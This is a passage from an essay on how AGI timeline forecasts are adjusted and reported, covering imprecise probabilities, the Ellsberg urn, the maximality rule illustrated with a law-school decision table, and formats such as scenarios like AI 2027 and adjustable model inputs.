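An adjustment is also hard to check when it combines several considerations. In the August update by Lifland and colleagues, Halstead cited early results in which a recent AI model matched expert humans at choosing research directions, which suggested an earlier date. He also expected more spending on computing power than the forecasting model's data assumed. But he thought problems with AI's reasoning and alignment might hold back automation, and he allowed for unknown delays. He then reduced the forecasting model's probabilities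 by about ten percentage points without saying how much each consideration contributed, so a reader who rejects one of them cannot tell how much of the adjustment would remain.

Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by publishing the model's result next to their own, as Lifland did in December. Giving a separate number for each adjustment would help further. If a forecaster wrote "one year later for data and six months later for mistakes", a reader could keep the first adjustment and drop the second.

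### Keeping every defensible median

Forecasts drawn by hand and forecasts adjusted after a simulation both end in a single distribution. Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about decisions under deep uncertainty, objects to settling on one. Suppose a modeller has reasons to set the median of an input at 40 and reasons to set it at 50, but no good way to weigh them. If the modeller picks 40, 50 or something in between, the forecast contains a preference that no reason supports. DiGiovanni would keep the whole range, though he still thinks some numbers are worse than others. For example, he would reject 2060 as a median date for AGI because AI is progressing too fast.

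Imprecise probability formalizes this idea by representing a belief as a set of probability distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion. When new evidence arrives, every member updates by Bayes's theorem. The committee's probability for an event is usually a range.

An example from Daniel Ellsberg shows why one distribution may not be enough. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, because they know the chance of red is one third. Many of them would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", because they know the chance of "not red" is two thirds. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, the first choice requires r > b and the second requires b + y > r + y, which means b > r. No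 single distribution satisfies both, but a set of distributions in which b runs from 0 to two thirds can represent the difference between a known chance and an unknown one.

A set of distributions can show uncertainty about where the centre belongs, which a single wider distribution does not. In the simple uplift model, suppose that nothing favours 2x over 1.6x or 2.5x for today's coding uplift, or 20x over 15x or 25x for the threshold. With a doubling time of 5 months, the central date for the Automated Coder could then be anywhere from December 2027 to November 2028. A forecaster who instead widened the distributions around 2x and 20x would spread out the early and late dates but leave the median near May 2028, and so would still claim to know the centre despite being very unsure when the milestone will arrive.

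### A choice with no verdict

With a set of distributions, a person can no longer just choose the option with the highest expected value, because each option has a different expected value under each distribution. The usual starting point is the maximality rule. If P is the set and E_p(A) is the expected value of option A under distribution p, the rule is:

prefer A to B only if E_p(A) > E_p(B) for every p in P

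Lifland's law-school example can show how this works. Suppose that law school takes three years, costs $300,000, and adds $50,000 a year to a student's income until AGI arrives or 35 years of work have passed. Suppose also that, as long as AGI has not arrived, its chance of arriving in the next year never changes. The median then fixes the whole distribution, and Lifland's 10% chance of AGI before graduation means a median of about 20 years. With a median of m years, the expected number of years at the higher income is

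(2^(−3/m) − 2^(−38/m)) × m / ln 2

If the median is 8 years, the student gets 8.5 years of extra income, worth about $424,000, and so gains $124,000 on average. The break-even median is 6 years. The table also includes a cheaper option, a one-year course that costs $20,000 and adds $10,000 a year to income until the same retirement date.

| Median time to AGI | Law school | One-year course | Neither |
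|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | −$64,000 | +$42,000 | $0 |
| 8 years | +$124,000 | +$82,000 | $0 |
| 10 years | +$234,000 | +$104,000 | $0 |

A student whose single distribution has a median of 8 years should go to law school. If the student instead finds medians from 5 to 10 years equally defensible, maximality rules out doing nothing, because the course is better than doing nothing under every one of them. But maximality doesn't favor either the course or law school, because the course is better at a median of 5 years and worse at 10. The course is the kind of plan titotal recommends, because its expected gain is positive under every timeline in the set, but that gain is less than half as large as law school's if the median is 10 years.

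The student is undecided between the two options rather than indifferent. If the student thought them equally good, a $10,000 scholarship would make law school the better choice. Under maximality, the scholarship leaves the student undecided, because law school is still worse than the course at 5 years.

Averaging the distributions would favor one option, but which one depends on the weights. Law school is worth about $12,000 more than the course if the 5-year and 10-year medians get equal weight, and about $12,000 less if the 5-year median gets 60%. DiGiovanni objects that someone who cannot weigh the reasons for two medians usually has no better way to choose those weights.

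### Objections to the set

One objection is that the edges of the set are arbitrary too. The student had no firm reason to stop at 5 years. If the set ran from 7.5 to 10 years instead, law school would be the best option under every distribution, so under maximality the student should choose it. A vague edge can therefore determine the decision, just as an arbitrary median can. DiGiovanni accepts that the edges are vague, but replies that having to make some arbitrary choices does not justify making all of them arbitrarily. That is a good defence when no plausible change to the edges would affect the decision, but in the student's case one would.

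Maximality can also leave too much undecided. One distribution is enough to block a preference, so the student gets the same answer whether nearly all the distributions in the set favour law school or only half do. The problem grows with the number of inputs, because modest ranges for each can combine into a very wide range of dates. For a large model like the AI Futures Model, few costly plans might be better than their alternatives under every distribution in the set.

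DiGiovanni replies that people can choose among the remaining options for other reasons. The student might want to be a lawyer or dread the debt. This also weakens Lifland's claim that decisions imply a timeline. Enrolling out of love for the law means taking the risk that AGI arrives early, but it does not show that the student expects AGI to arrive late.

Another objection is that forecasters who state exact probabilities do much better than chance on geopolitical questions, so their exact numbers must contain information. DiGiovanni answers that this record shows only how much precision is useful in that field. AGI resembles past events less than geopolitical questions do, and forecasters get less feedback on their guesses about it. He would widen the range as the question becomes less familiar.

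One of AI 2027's forecasters agreed with DiGiovanni that nobody can estimate the inputs precisely, but still thought the model worth publishing because it offered a new framework and made the forecasters' reasoning easier to follow. DiGiovanni thought a range of forecasts would show that reasoning more honestly. The positions are compatible, since a forecaster could run the same model at several defensible medians and publish all the results.

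### Ways to report the forecast

A single combined curve is the easiest format to use, but it hides the most information. In August 2026, Lifland gave a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, Halstead gave 60% and Kokotajlo gave just under 90%. Their average is about two thirds, which none of them believed. Separate curves for each author show this disagreement and let readers give more weight to the author whose reasons they find most convincing.

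Even one person's curve can look more stable than that person's views are. A forecaster commenting on the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues had first placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, but decided after rechecking the numbers that they were close to Lifland's. The forecaster admitted that these views "aren't that stable on reflection". A range of medians would have expressed this instability better than either answer. But a forecaster who gives a wide enough range can never be wrong, so the range should exclude some outcomes that people consider possible.

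Publishing the results of several methods side by side shows how much the forecast date depends on the method. In November, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work and got mid-2028 for an AI that makes human researchers obsolete. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research that AI had automated gave late 2027. Readers who distrust employees' estimates can use the second date instead.

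A scenario is the most vivid format. Lifland said on AXRP that his group wrote AI 2027 because it knew of no good scenario that followed the development of AI all the way through. The AI Futures Project compares the exercise to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which cannot predict a war but can leave participants better prepared for one. A scenario also makes many specific predictions that people can check before the final milestone. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was 58% to 66% of the predicted pace when averaged over categories, and 75% when averaged over individual predictions. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's rapid climb from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

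The drawback is that readers remember the story's date and forget the distribution. A forecaster's own summary can have the same effect. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying it seems "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". The forecast behind that statement gave only a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the author, that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Publishing several contrasting scenarios would make readers less likely to mistake one for the forecast, but each takes a lot of work to write.

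Adjustable inputs, like those on the AI Futures Project's website, let readers replace the forecasters' judgements with their own. They are less useful to someone who, like Naam, objects to the kind of task the model is based on.

Readers also need evidence to choose a setting. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic preparing the November report, but the company redacted evidence it considered proprietary, according to Mother Jones. A reader can enter METR's estimate of the acceleration, or a lower one, but cannot examine the redacted evidence that would help them choose.
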